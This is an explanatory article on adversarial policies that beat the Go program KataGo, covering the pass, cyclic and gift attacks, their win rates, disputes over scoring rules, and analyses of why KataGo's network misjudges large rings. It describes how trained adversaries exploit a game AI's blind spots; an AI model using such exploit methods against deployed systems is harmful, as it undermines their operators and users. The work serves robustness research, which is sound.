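# Are the exploits of superhuman Go and other game AIs narrow artifacts?

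## What happened when superhuman Go programs were beaten?

An adversarial policy is a way of playing that beats a particular opponent by provoking its mistakes, without being good play in general. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) describes two such policies against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, which plays far better than any human professional. One policy won almost every game by capturing large ring-shaped groups of stones that KataGo had rated as safe. An amateur player on the research team then learned the method and beat top programs without a computer's help.

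The result was startling because Go programs had seemed unbeatable. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016, and Go programs have only grown stronger since. Tseng (2023) recalls in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* that Lee came to call them an "entity that cannot be defeated". People who accept the new results disagree about how broadly they apply. Some see a local defect in one program or one game, while others see a sign that great average ability does little to protect a trained system from gross and repeatable failures.

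### The game

In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, which is 19 by 19 in the standard game. Stones don't move once placed. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and each empty point directly next to a group is one of its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes it from the board.

An eye is an empty space enclosed by a group. If a group has only one eye, the opponent can capture it by filling its outside liberties and then the eye. A group with two separate eyes is permanently safe, because the opponent cannot fill both at once. Players call a group alive if it has two eyes or can certainly make them, and dead if the opponent can capture it whatever its owner does. Dead stones often stay on the board for the rest of the game, since neither side gains much by playing more moves there.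 When two opposing groups surround each other and neither has two eyes, the players race to fill each other's liberties, and the first to finish captures the other's group. A dead group can therefore become alive again if its owner first captures the stones around it.

A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Under the rules in these experiments, each side then counts its stones and the empty areas that it alone borders, and White receives 6.5 extra points, called komi, for moving second. Most rule sets also forbid any move that recreates an earlier whole-board position.

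### How KataGo chooses a move

David Wu, KataGo's creator, published the program in 2019. Its core is a neural network that takes in a board position and gives two outputs: a probability for each possible next move, and an estimate of who will win. A tree search then uses both outputs to look ahead. At each step down the tree, from a position x, the search follows the move c with the highest value of

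V(c) + α · P(c) · √(N(x) − 1) / (1 + N(c))

V(c) is the average winning estimate over all the positions examined so far beyond c, P(c) is the network's probability for the move, N counts positions examined, and α is a constant. (On the opponent's turns, the search subtracts the second term and looks for the lowest value instead.) The first term steers the search towards moves that look good, and the second towards moves that have a high network probability but have been explored little so far. Each such walk, which Go programmers call a visit, adds one position to the tree. KataGo then favours the move whose branch received the most visits.

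The search can correct the network's mistakes only as far ahead as it reaches. If the network wrongly rates a group as safe, the error carries over to every position in the tree, and the average V stays wrong until the search follows the right line deep enough for the group's fate to be obvious.

KataGo learned by playing against itself. Training moves the network's move probabilities towards the choices of the tree search, and its estimate of the chance of winning towards the actual result of each game. A better network improves the search, which then produces better training data for the network. The version that Wang and colleagues attacked, the strongest reliably rated one at the time, had trained on about 57 million self-play games.

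KataGo's strength without any search is roughly that of a top-100 European player. Wang and colleagues put the threshold for superhuman play at 128 visits per move; Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, put it at 64. These estimates are indirect. The 2022 estimate starts from another program, ELF OpenGo, which won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals, and then uses matches between programs to estimate KataGo's strength. This gives KataGo a rating of about 4,500 at 512 visits, against 3,845 for the best human. The method assumes that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C by a predictable margin, but the adversary is a counterexample. Still, most of the headline results come from KataGo at 4,096 visits, which would be superhuman even if the true threshold were ten times the estimate.

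### From the pass attack to the cyclic attack

Adam Gleave and others showed in 2020 that trained adversaries could beat simulated robots that had learned by self-play. Those robots performed well below human level, so they might have lost only because they were weak. Testing superhuman Go programs could rule out this explanation.

The team's first successful attack, made public in November 2022, was the pass attack, in which KataGo passes too early and the game ends with its territory still unsecured. The adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo without search, but the attack stopped working when KataGo searched with 32 or more visits. Many Go players were unimpressed, since two humans would have scored the final positions as wins for KataGo. In the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go* (2022), an early reply attributed the whole paper to a misunderstanding about counting.

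Wang and colleagues then hand-coded a rule that forbids KataGo to pass while it still has legal moves outside its own secure territory. The pass adversary lost all 1,000 games against this protected version. The team trained a new adversary against it, and this one found the cyclic attack, which does not rely on passing. By mid-December 2022 Wu was adding ring-shaped positions to KataGo's training to fix this new weakness. Pelrine, the amateur who had learned the attack, drew wider attention when the Financial Times reported his victory and described him as one level below the top amateur ranking.

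By the time the full paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2023, the team had trained its adversary further, and it was winning again against the updated KataGo, though less often. In 2024, Tseng and colleagues, an overlapping team, studied three defences: training on prepared ring positions, repeated rounds of attack and repair, and a different type of network. Newly trained adversaries beat all three. The study appeared in 2025 at the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) conference.

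### One game, stage by stage

Pelrine annotated a typical cyclic game in *Game analysis*, on the project's website. KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits a move and the protection against early passing. The adversary played White with 600 visits. This adversary was an earlier version than the one behind the main results, but its plan was the same.

White opened badly. By move 9 KataGo estimated its winning chances at above 90%, and Pelrine agrees that a strong human playing Black would have had a large advantage from there. At move 20 White began a small square group in one quarter of the board that was dead by any normal judgment. White played most of the other stones on the second and third lines from the edge, so Black took the centre. Pelrine suspects that this helped White later, because KataGo was strong enough in the centre to leave White's moves there unanswered.

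Black meanwhile surrounded the small white group, forming the closed ring of stones that White needed.

At move 74 White started to bring the "dead" stones into play and to build a second wall outside the first. This took more than a hundred moves, during which Black had many chances to break out by capturing some of the stones on the outside or linking the ring to another of its groups. Until White's move 189, one simple defensive move would have saved the ring and won Black the game by a huge margin. Pelrine thinks a person who had played for only a few months might have found it, but KataGo played elsewhere. After move 189 nothing could save the ring. Play went on for another 109 moves, and White won by 83.5 points.

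KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning drops only late in the game. In a second game on the same page, with 4,096 visits, the estimate was 91% at move 248, below 1% at move 250, above 99% at move 254, below 1% at move 266, 99% at move 268 and below 1% at move 272. The adversary, playing Black, captured the ring on move 273. Wang and colleagues found that the typical pattern is simpler. KataGo's estimate stays above 99% for most of the game and then collapses, often one move before the capture.

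Pelrine's team also looked at ten games that the adversary lost and found a ring, or a ring with one stone missing, in every one. In four of them, the adversary could have made the capture but misplayed it. In the other six, KataGo broke through the outer wall, usually with moves that a player far ahead might make anyway to tidy up the board, so the escapes are weak evidence that the program had detected a threat.

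### How often it worked

The fully trained cyclic adversary used 600 visits in all the matches below. "Protected" means that KataGo had the rule against early passing.

| KataGo version | Visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected | no search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Unprotected | no search | 1,000 | 100% |
| Protected | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Unprotected | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
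| Unprotected | 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| Unprotected | 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues trained the cyclic adversary against a protected version of KataGo, so it might have learned only to exploit the protection. Another of their adversaries did exploit it, by steering the protected KataGo into positions where the right move was to pass, and that adversary lost to the ordinary version. The cyclic adversary did slightly better without the protection than with it, which rules out this explanation.

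The last two rows rest on far fewer games. With 50 games, a 72% win rate is compatible with a true rate of about 58% to 84%, so the drop from 82% to 72% could be chance, but the drop from 97% could not. The match at ten million visits also ran 1,024 search threads in parallel, which tends to weaken play somewhat at a given number of visits. That setting is still far beyond ordinary use, since a single move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

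More search helps because the capture lies several moves ahead. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo had chosen a losing move at 1,600 visits and ran the search again with larger budgets. At 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of the ten. But against deeper search, the adversary set up its captures further in advance. In 25 sampled wins against KataGo at 1,600 visits, KataGo's last chance to save itself came on average 6.4 moves before the capture. Against KataGo at ten million visits, the average was 8.4 moves, so even a deeper search could miss the capture. The team also gave KataGo a billion visits in each of five positions from games it had lost at a million, and it chose a losing move in all five.

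The scores look all-or-nothing. In the sample games on the project page *Cyclic attack*, the adversary beats KataGo at 4,096 visits by between 47.5 and 133.5 points and loses by 155.5 and 231.5. Close games between strong players end within a few points. In these games the result depends on one capture, and when it fails the adversary has almost nothing else on the board.

### Beginners beat the adversary

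Tony Wang, the paper's lead author and a novice at Go, beat the cyclic adversary twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points, as recorded in *Human games*. He also beat the pass adversary twice, by more than 250 points each time. The team ran the cyclic adversary on KGS, an online Go server, for a month. It played over 2,300 games and settled at around 17 kyu, a beginner's rank.

These games were not quite fair to the adversary, because its search predicted the replies KataGo would make even when it was playing humans. Wang and colleagues expect that a better model of human play would have changed little, since the adversary already transfers poorly between versions of KataGo. That is a conjecture, but the games support it. An opponent who notices the ring forming can defend it with an ordinary move, and the rest of the adversary's play is too weak to make up for that.

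The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and beginners beat the adversary. This relation is non-transitive, as in rock-paper-scissors. A player stronger than KataGo in the usual sense would also beat nearly everyone KataGo beats. Wang and colleagues used non-transitivity as their test for an exploit. If their training had produced a better Go player more efficiently, they would have counted it as progress in computer Go and hesitated to call it an attack.

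No program plays Go perfectly, and a perfect opponent would presumably beat KataGo most of the time. A fixed player's exploitability is the gap between what the best possible opponent can achieve against it and what perfect play by both sides would yield. Calculating it for Go is infeasible, but an adversary's win rate gives a lower bound. With colours shared evenly and no ties, perfect play on both sides yields each player half the games, so a 97.3% win rate puts KataGo's exploitability at 47 percentage points or more, out of a possible 50. Either a brilliant opponent or a bad one could have that win rate, and the adversary's games against novices show that it was a bad one.

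These defeats are also evidence against a reassuring idea about self-play. Wojciech Czarnecki and others argued in 2020 that games like Go become more transitive as players improve, so circular relations, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, should affect beginners and fade near the top. KataGo is near the top, yet it is still part of such a circle.

### Six things that "narrow" can mean

Critics who call these exploits narrow are making several different claims, and an experiment that refutes one may leave the others untouched.

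According to the claim about rules, KataGo lost only under a scoring convention that people do not use. This fits the pass attack. If the claim is right, the wins will vanish once the program and its opponent both use human scoring.

One hypothesis is that KataGo misjudges rings because it uses a convolutional network, which builds up its picture of the board from small neighbouring patches. If that is right, a strong program with a different kind of network should judge rings correctly.

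Other critics note that the adversary trained for a long time against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query its network at will, which a real-world attacker may be unable to do. They accept that the exploit is real but argue that someone who could only play against the program would be unable to find it.

The exploit might also be specific to KataGo, caused by some accident of its code or training history. If so, an attack learned on KataGo should fail against other superhuman programs.

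A more hopeful explanation is that KataGo's training included too few large rings, because they almost never arise in normal games. If so, training on enough examples should fix the fault, and the fix should hold against an attacker who trains again afterwards.

Some readers could accept that the weakness is deep and shared among Go programs, but still consider it narrow because they attribute it to Go itself or to training by self-play. They could accept everything in the table above, and every failed repair since, and still think the results provide little evidence about systems that learn in other ways and do other tasks.

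## Do the exploits depend on unusual rules?

Some of the exploits could depend on unusual rules while others do not. The pass attack works only because people and computers count a finished Go board differently. The cyclic attack would win under any method of counting. A third exploit, the gift attack, depends on the rule against repeating a position.

### Counting with and without dead stones

Wang and colleagues scored their games under a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, which John Tromp and Bill Taylor wrote to be as simple and logical as possible. Tromp's page *The game of Go* lists the rules in ten statements. Each player counts her stones and the empty points that "reach" only her colour. An empty point reaches a colour if a path of neighbouring empty points connects it to a stone of that colour. Nobody decides which stones are dead, so a hopeless stone still counts for its owner.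 The empty points around it reach both colours and so count for neither player.

When two humans stop playing, they normally agree on which stones are dead, take them off the board and then count. If they disagree, they play on or ask a referee. On KGS, players under Chinese rules who disagree undo the end of the game and play the position out.

An invented position shows how much the two methods can differ. Black holds a corner of 80 points, 30 with black stones and 50 empty. Black also has 10 stones scattered over the rest of the board, all dead by any normal judgment. White has 70 stones. The other 201 of the board's 361 points are empty and reach both colours. Komi is 7.5, a common value in human games. The experiments used 6.5, which would not change the winner here.

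| Method | Black | White | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tromp-Taylor | 80 + 10 = 90 | 70 + 7.5 = 77.5 | Black wins by 12.5 |
| Human scoring | 80 | 70 + 201 + 10 + 7.5 = 288.5 | White wins by 208.5 |

White could have avoided the loss under Tromp-Taylor rules by capturing the ten stones, which would not have lowered its score. These rules use area scoring, in which a stone inside a player's own territory is worth the same as the empty point it fills.

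KataGo's version of the rules, which the experiments used, automatically removes some dead stones. Under KataGo's published rules, a group is pass-alive if the opponent could not capture it even by playing move after move while its owner always passed. A region is pass-alive territory if only pass-alive groups of one colour border it and all but at most one of its points touch such a group. Before counting, the program removes enemy stones from this territory. This shortens training games and should affect correct play only in extremely contrived positions.

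The modification does not help White in the example. If White only passed, Black could eventually surround and capture the wall around that large open area, so the area isn't pass-alive and the ten stones stay on the board.

The British Go Association's *Comparison of Some Go Rules* describes the Tromp-Taylor rules as very similar to New Zealand's but not widely used. Tromp's page offers a shortcut that lets human players agree, after two passes, on which stones to remove. Under it, only four passes end the game with the board as it stands. In the experiments, two passes ended the game and no stones were removed by agreement.

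### How the pass attack won

The pass adversary takes one corner, leaves the rest of the board to KataGo and places weak stones there. KataGo, apparently far ahead, passes. The adversary passes too, and the count comes out much as in the example. FAR AI, the research organisation where several of the attackers worked, concedes on its page *Pass attack* that KataGo's high estimate of its chances is "in a way" right, because it could easily have captured most of the stray stones.

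Training the adversary took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one V100, a data-centre graphics processor, which is only 0.13% of the computing that went into KataGo. After about 92,000 training games, it won almost every game against KataGo playing without search.

Wang and colleagues examined 250 such games. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of them, and won the other three, in which it did not pass. In every game, after KataGo's last stone, its network estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5%. On average, the network predicted a win by 134.5 points when KataGo was one move away from losing by 86. The adversary's much smaller network estimated the adversary's chance of winning at 98.6%, close to the 98.8% of games it won. A small network can therefore evaluate these positions correctly if it has trained on enough of them.

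Much simpler programs could also exploit KataGo's habit of passing too early. The team wrote one that placed random stones along the edge of the board, and it won 45% of its games as White against KataGo without search. A version of KataGo from about a quarter of the way through training lost every game it played without search against random moves. The simple programs usually won because KataGo passed before either side had much secure territory, so komi, the 6.5 extra points given to White, decided the game. None of them did well once KataGo used four visits a move.

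Search removes the error because it examines the opponent's reply. If KataGo's search tries a pass and then a pass in return, the simulated game ends, and the program uses an exact score in place of its network's estimate. Two moves of lookahead are enough to find the loss, provided that the search visits that reply.

An adversary can delay this slightly by predicting KataGo more accurately. The usual method takes KataGo's replies directly from its network, without simulating its search. With this method, the pass adversary won 15% of its games against KataGo at 8 visits. A much slower method runs KataGo's full search at every KataGo turn the adversary considers, which models KataGo exactly except for the randomness in its search. This raised the win rate at 8 visits to 88%, but at 16 visits the adversary won only 8% of games even with the slower method.

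The team's first public abstract had made a larger claim. *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* reported wins in more than half of the games against KataGo with "near-superhuman" search, also by getting it to end the game early. Wu reproduced the error in the network alone, but with even a tiny amount of search in the published positions, KataGo no longer passed. Some people suspected a bug in the code that ran the automatic matches. The later figures for the pass attack, which show a win rate near zero at 16 visits, are much closer to what Wu saw.

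### Was it a technicality?

Some Go players dismissed the pass attack in strong terms. In *Potential rank inflation on OGS* (2022), a thread on the Online Go Server forum, one player wrote that the team had beaten the server or the rule set, and that the adversary was "just winning on some technicality". Another pointed out that every rule set on that server includes a stage for removing dead stones. In a Reddit discussion opened by xutw21, a strong amateur called the paper "completely worthless research", and someone else compared it to a bug report.

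A commenter called ChristianKl went further and argued that the behaviour was a point in KataGo's favour. People play against KataGo and study with it, and they would be annoyed if it captured every dead stone before passing. On this argument, KataGo did what its users want and lost only because the researchers had replaced human scoring with a rule that is easier for a computer to apply.

KataGo did not train only under human-style scoring, which weakens the argument. Its network receives the current rules as input, and its training games varied those rules at random. Wang and colleagues chose a setting at least as common in training as any other. Wu estimated that this exact setting supplied a few percent of the training data, or as much as 10% to 20% counting variants whose differences don't affect the attack. Wang and colleagues had also switched off KataGo's optional features for passing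 sooner against human opponents.

Kellin Pelrine, who later joined the team, made a more careful version of the objection in the Reddit thread. He argued that KataGo's training did not require it to capture stones inside pass-alive territory, but the test did, and that this difference accounted for the whole exploit. Adam Gleave, one of the paper's lead authors, replied that the scoring code was the same in both cases and that KataGo's territory in these games was not pass-alive. Pelrine asked why Black's corner then counted, since it wasn't pass-alive either. Gleave answered that it contained no white stones. If KataGo had placed a single stone there, even a dead one, the corner would have counted for neither player and KataGo would have won.

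The example above supports Gleave. One white stone in Black's corner leaves 49 empty points there that reach both colours, and White wins by 78.5 to 40 if the game ends at once. Pelrine accepted that there was "something more than just an exploit against the rules".

In another discussion, a Go player who had blamed the result on a mismatch between training and test rules also changed their mind after looking up the definition of pass-alive. The stray stones were plainly outside any pass-alive territory, so KataGo would have lost with or without the modification. ChristianKl noted that the situation was less clear-cut than it had first appeared.

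The effect of search is also hard to reconcile with the idea that KataGo was playing by different rules. Search applies the rules in force, and KataGo stopped passing once it had enough search to check the consequence of passing. If it had been trying to win under human scoring, extra search would have given it no reason to stop.

The remaining objection is about how much the result matters. Under the rules people use, KataGo had won these games, so the pass attack is no evidence that it misjudges which stones are alive. Wu thought the network's job was to suggest moves for the search to examine, and he noted in the Reddit thread that KataGo uses millions of visits per move in serious matches. He found the work good and interesting overall but objected to calling KataGo "near-superhuman" at 64 visits. That may be roughly the minimum for superhuman play in familiar positions, and he saw no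 reason to expect the same strength in positions so unlike those in its training. Another commenter argued that teaching the network to spot such traps would use up capacity it needs for ordinary play.

Some programs do play without search, however, and Gleave pointed out that such bots regularly beat strong players on KGS. A former moderator of the Online Go Server recalled in the forum thread that a cheater had already exploited a similar weakness there, using several accounts to provoke a bot into passing prematurely. The moderator shut down the related bots, and they returned a few days later with a fairly easy fix. So a bot can lose games by passing prematurely even on a server where players remove dead stones before counting.

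It is less clear why training left the habit in place. Wang and colleagues conjecture that the adversary's games look very different from those KataGo played against itself. A commenter in the Reddit thread suggested this could be because any player who searches can refute an opponent who scatters hopeless stones and hopes for an early pass, so neither side tries it in self-play and the network seldom learns the danger.

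KataGo's training under different rules may be another contributing cause. Some of its training games used Japanese-style territory scoring, under which two passes lead to two further phases of play before the count. Players can capture dead stones in those phases without losing points, so an early pass is harmless in those games, but it can be fatal under Tromp-Taylor scoring. To tell the two cases apart, the network has to use its input about the rules in positions where that input rarely changes the result.

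The critics were wrong about why the pass attack works, because KataGo had trained on the rules under which it failed. But they were mostly right that the attack matters little, since it works only under a scoring method that few people use and against a program that barely searches.

### The ban on passing, and why the ring attack survives it

The hand-coded ban on early passing tested whether passing was the cause. Under the ban, KataGo cannot pass until its only legal moves lie inside its own pass-alive territory. By then, automatic clearing removes any enemy stones left in that territory, so the trick no longer works. KataGo also cannot play inside that territory, because a program unable to pass might otherwise fill in its own liberties and lose safe groups.

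The pass adversary never beat the protected KataGo, which remained about as strong as before. The protected version won 456 of 1,000 games against the ordinary version when neither side searched, and 461 of 1,000 at 2,048 visits.

The ban introduced a weakness in seki, a stand-off in which two groups share their last liberties and whoever plays there first loses stones. In one position that Wang and colleagues show, ordinary KataGo passes as Black and wins by 8.5 points. The protected version has to move, so it plays into the shared liberties and loses by 25.5 points.

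The cyclic attack does not depend on the scoring method, because it captures KataGo's stones during play, so their status is not in dispute when the game is scored. Suppose the captured ring has 60 stones. Under area scoring, KataGo loses 60 points for its stones and the adversary gains 60 for the points they leave empty, a swing of 120. Under Japanese territory scoring, stones on the board are worth nothing, but the adversary gets 60 points for its prisoners and 60 for the new territory, also a swing of 120.

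In two of the hand-played games in FAR AI's *Positional adversarial training*, KataGo resigned after Pelrine trapped its ring of stones, so neither game had to be scored.

One later cyclic adversary depends on a KataGo setting that restricts passing. FAR AI's *Iterated adversarial training* describes how this adversary stalls by passing in the first few moves. When KataGo is White, it could pass in reply and win immediately by komi, but the default setting forbids this. Switching the setting off defeats the adversary. The other cyclic adversaries do not depend on it.

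The player who started the Online Go Server thread agreed that the pass attack was not really a win. They said they wanted to see a "true" adversarial attack on KataGo but doubted that one was possible. On 30 November 2022, they pointed readers to the new version of the paper and its "much better adversarial attacks".

### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues found the gift attack in 2024, against a version of KataGo that had already trained on ring positions. The attack depends on a particular rule, but not on how the board is scored.

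Go needs a rule against repetition because two players could otherwise capture and recapture the same stones forever. The basic rule, called ko, forbids immediately recapturing a single stone if that would restore the previous position. The broader superko rule forbids recreating any earlier whole-board position. Positional superko compares only the stones on the board, while situational superko also takes into account whose turn it is. Tromp prefers the positional version for its simplicity, arguing that the difference matters only in exceedingly rare cases.

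The gift attack depends on one of those cases, an exchange players call "sending two, returning one". The exchange in its simplest form involves three neighbouring points in a row, A, B and C, next to an adversary group that would normally die.

| Move | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, KataGo to play | empty | KataGo | empty |
| 1. KataGo plays A | KataGo | KataGo | empty |
| 2. Adversary plays C and captures two stones | empty | empty | adversary |
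| 3. KataGo wants to play B and capture one stone | empty | KataGo | empty |

Move 3 would restore the starting position, so positional superko forbids it. KataGo has to play somewhere else, and the adversary fills B, which connects its stone at C to the rest of its group and leaves A as an eye. If the group already has another eye, it is permanently safe.

Under situational superko, KataGo could have recaptured, because the board would have returned to its position before the exchange but with the adversary to move instead of KataGo. Basic ko would also have allowed the recapture. But KataGo would have gained nothing, since the result would have been the same as if it had passed.

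A game on FAR AI's page shows the whole attack. By move 24, KataGo, playing with 512 visits a move, put its chance of winning at 98%. From move 206 it repeatedly offered the adversary two stones, at first without harm. At move 263, the adversary made an eye for a group at the top of the board that should have died, after which another gift there would save the group. KataGo offered one at move 344. The adversary captured the two stones at move 345, superko barred KataGo from recapturing, and move 347 gave the group its second eye. KataGo still appeared to be ahead, but at move 366 the same thing happened on the left side, and the adversary won by 10.5 points.

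The gift adversary trained with 6% as much compute as KataGo and won 91% of its games against it at 512 visits, a search level well above the study's threshold for superhuman play. This makes it a more serious exploit than the pass attack, which had nearly stopped working at 16 visits. The gift adversary wins less often as KataGo searches more, and at high visit counts it is less effective than the cyclic attacks.

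Pelrine copied the attack by hand and won, but only against KataGo at one visit. When people tried it at 256 and 512 visits, they could build the right shapes and keep the rest of the board stable, but KataGo never offered the stones. The team suspects that the attacker has to balance the value of moves across the board very precisely, so that KataGo doesn't find a much better move elsewhere but also doesn't search the local area deeply enough to find the danger.

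There is a reasonable case that this exploit depends on unusual rules. According to KataGo's current rules page, Chinese tournaments normally use basic ko, even though the written Chinese rules appear to require positional superko. Under basic ko, KataGo could have recaptured. But positional superko is common in computer Go, and the Online Go Server also applies it in games under Chinese rules. KataGo had also trained with superko rules, and its network has an input that marks the moves they currently forbid. At the moment of the gift, that input doesn't yet mark the recapture, which becomes illegal only after the adversary has taken the two stones. The network would have to anticipate the ban from the type of superko rule in force.

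Wu examined the network's raw outputs in these positions and found that its predictions did not vary when he changed the superko rule. The blind spot affects both the move probabilities and the estimate of who will win, but it is only two or three moves deep, so it is easier for search to repair than the misjudged rings are.

Wu's best guess is that the network has overgeneralised. The same shape appears fairly often in ordinary games, where a different order of moves makes it harmless, and the choice of superko rule makes no difference in well over 99.9% of positions. The network therefore had little chance in training to learn that the rule reverses the result for this particular shape and order of moves.

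## Is the cyclic weakness a quirk of convolutional networks?

The scoring rules cannot explain the cyclic attack, so the next possible cause is the neural network. Every Go program that had proved vulnerable to the attack by 2023 used a convolutional network, though for two closed-source programs this is only very probable. Such networks work from small patches of the board, while a large ring can spread over a quarter of it or more. David Wu explained how such a network could come to misjudge rings, through a way of counting liberties that takes little computation and a shortage of rings in the training games. Experiments with other types of network have since shown that the weakness does not require convolution, but the rest of his explanation has held up.

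### Passing totals along a group

Each convolutional layer of KataGo's network updates every point on the board using the values in the three-by-three patch centred on it, so information travels one point per layer. Wu, posting on the forum LessWrong as polytope, compared this in 2023 to a game of telephone, because information must pass from neighbour to neighbour over dozens of steps to cross the board. Training adjusts each of those steps separately.

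An easy way to count a group's liberties under these limits is to pass running totals along its stones. If a stone receives a total of three from its eastern neighbour and has one liberty of its own, to the north, it passes a total of four to its western neighbour. Another total travels the opposite way, so each stone can add what arrives from both sides to its own liberties.

For a chain of stones numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, let e(i) be the number of liberties next to stone i, and assume that no two stones share one. The total travelling up the chain follows the rule

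R(i, t + 1) = R(i − 1, t) + e(i − 1)

and the total travelling down it follows

L(i, t + 1) = L(i + 1, t) + e(i + 1)

Both start at zero. After t steps, stone i's estimate for the whole group is e(i) + R(i, t) + L(i, t).

A toy case, far simpler than anything inside KataGo, shows where this goes wrong. Twenty stones stand in a line, and stones 1, 6, 11 and 16 have one liberty each. Now bend the line into a closed ring with the same four liberties, for example a six-by-six square frame around a four-by-four interior. Stone 3 has no liberty of its own, and its estimate develops like this:

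| Steps | Stone 3 in the line | Stone 3 in the ring |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 4 |
| 20 | 4 | 8 |
| 40 | 4 | 16 |

In the line, the totals stop growing once they include every liberty between stone 3 and the two ends. A ring has no ends, so the totals keep growing. After 40 steps, each total has gone round the ring twice and counted every liberty twice, and the two directions together give 16. Ten steps would give the right count for this ring but are too few for the line, and long lines of stones are common in Go. The network that Wang and colleagues attacked had 40 blocks of layers, enough for 40 steps.

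The toy error also makes a ring look safer than it is, as KataGo does with the rings it is about to lose. Replacing stone 13 with an enemy stone turns the ring into a line of 19 stones, and the estimate returns to 4.

The method is exact for any group without a loop, including groups with many branches, which Wu calls trees. Tiny rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, also cause no trouble, because a few layers can cover the whole shape, such rings are extremely common, and the network has to recognise them anyway to judge whether a group has two eyes.

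### Two concepts of a liberty

Another participant in the same discussion saw KataGo's failure as evidence against the idea that different learning systems converge on the same natural concepts. Few concepts are clearer than a liberty in Go, yet KataGo seemed to have learned something that only resembles it. Wu replied that there are two simple concepts here, which rarely differ in ordinary games.

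One way to count a group's liberties is to count the different empty points next to it, as the rules define them. The other is a running sum, which takes the empty points next to one stone and adds the same sum for each neighbouring stone of that colour, without turning straight back. It also includes a correction where the group touches one empty point from several sides. The rules' definition is mathematically neater, but the running sum is easier to compute because it needs no record of the points already counted. Programmers make a similar mistake when they write code to explore linked points and forget to keep a list of those already visited, so the code works on trees but fails when the links form a loop.

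Wu estimated that large rings whose safety is in real doubt probably arise naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. A notable case comes up in top professional play only every few years, and Go commentators usually treat it as news. The running sum would therefore work in almost every game, and training would do little to make the network devote capacity to a better method.

He was more than 70% confident that this was qualitatively right, or at least that convolution and scarce data together mainly caused the failure. He said he had no direct evidence that the network computes a running sum.

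### Cutting the ring

Wu was replying to a post whose author doubted that the tree theory could fully explain the weakness, since KataGo solves simpler life-and-death problems that involve liberties inside a group. Wu answered that those problems contain no large ring, so KataGo's success on them supports the theory. He had also edited many positions in which KataGo went wrong. If he cut the ring but kept the group inside it surrounded, the misjudgement went away. It made no difference whether most of the ring's liberties lay outside it or were shared with the inner group.

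Wang and colleagues built pairs of positions for the same purpose. In one pair, which they constructed by hand, swapping the colours of two adjacent stones closes or opens the ring but leaves the score, the liberty counts, the best moves and the fate of every group the same. Another pair comes from a game that a member of the team played against KataGo. Its two positions differ by a single stone, which changes the score by at most one point. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions in each pair very differently.

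These comparisons are good evidence that a closed ring triggers the error, because they hold almost everything else constant. They are weaker evidence that the error concerns liberties, because KataGo could instead be misjudging the ring's eyes. An eye is normally false if the opponent can capture part of its wall and force the owner to fill the space. In a ring, the same eye may be real, because the wall's stones also connect around the ring. When Wu wrote ring positions for KataGo's training in December 2022, he varied both the number of liberties and the number of eyes that look false but are real.

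KataGo was nearly certain of winning until about a move before the capture, which fits Wu's theory but does little to confirm it. Wang and colleagues also measured the difference between KataGo's estimate and the eventual result throughout each game. In games that the adversary won, this error stayed well above its normal level for most of the game and came close to that level only 40 to 50 moves from the end. The adversary's own estimates changed much more slowly and were less confident. But any serious misjudgement of the ring would produce the same pattern, whatever its cause.

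The adversary's training history is harder to reconcile with the theory. At around 220 million training steps, the adversary was beating KataGo without search by capturing large groups with few liberties, and most of these groups were not rings. The adversary left many single stones around the group that KataGo could have captured. KataGo would often fill one of its own last two liberties to keep two groups connected, and then lose both. A counting method that fails only on loops would not make this mistake.

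This early method won almost no games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. The adversary mostly attacked rings from about 270 million steps, but it struggled against search until nearly 500 million, when it had learned to prepare captures further ahead. KataGo's raw network therefore seems to have a wider problem with the liberties of large groups, and with rings the problem is bad enough to survive a deep search.

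Wang and colleagues also found that KataGo misjudged a ring with one stone missing, although in the toy case a gap stops the totals and corrects the count. A real Go network cannot treat every gap as a break, because stones often connect without touching. In a bamboo joint, for instance, two pairs of stones face each other across a one-point gap, and if the opponent plays on one of the two points between them, the owner connects by playing on the other. Any useful count has to cross such joints. A later adversary won by luring KataGo into forming rings that contained bamboo joints and then threatening to split one.

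### Layer 26

Wang and colleagues also looked for the error inside the network. They ran pairs of positions through it without search and compared the activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. A layer has 256 channels, each holding one number for every point on the board.

Closing or cutting the ring in a position changed the activations in layer 25 fairly little. In layer 26, two or three channels differed strongly, especially the ones the team labelled M4 and K15. The same channels stood out in the hand-made pair of positions and in the pair from a real game. The difference was fainter when the ring was safe in any case. These channels no longer stood out when the team edited a position whose ring was already broken, so the effect does not come from moving just any stone.

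The team then compared nine versions of KataGo from successive stages of training, the last two of which had trained on ring positions. On a ring position, the eight other versions barely differed from the attacked one up to about layer 11. After that, the most recent version began to differ more, markedly around layer 16 and especially around layers 21 and 22. In layer 26, the most recent version's additional training had changed M4 and K15 much as cutting the ring did.

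Wang and colleagues cautioned that these channels may not be the root cause, because the differences between versions begin in earlier layers. Another reason for doubt is that M4 and K15 differed over the entire board, whereas an inflated count should show up on the stones of the ring. The two channels may carry an overall judgement, such as who is winning, which changes whenever the network evaluates the ring differently. The sign of the difference also depended on whose turn it was, which would fit that interpretation. Altering the two channels and checking whether KataGo's estimate improved would have been a stronger test, and the team suggested such interventions for future work.

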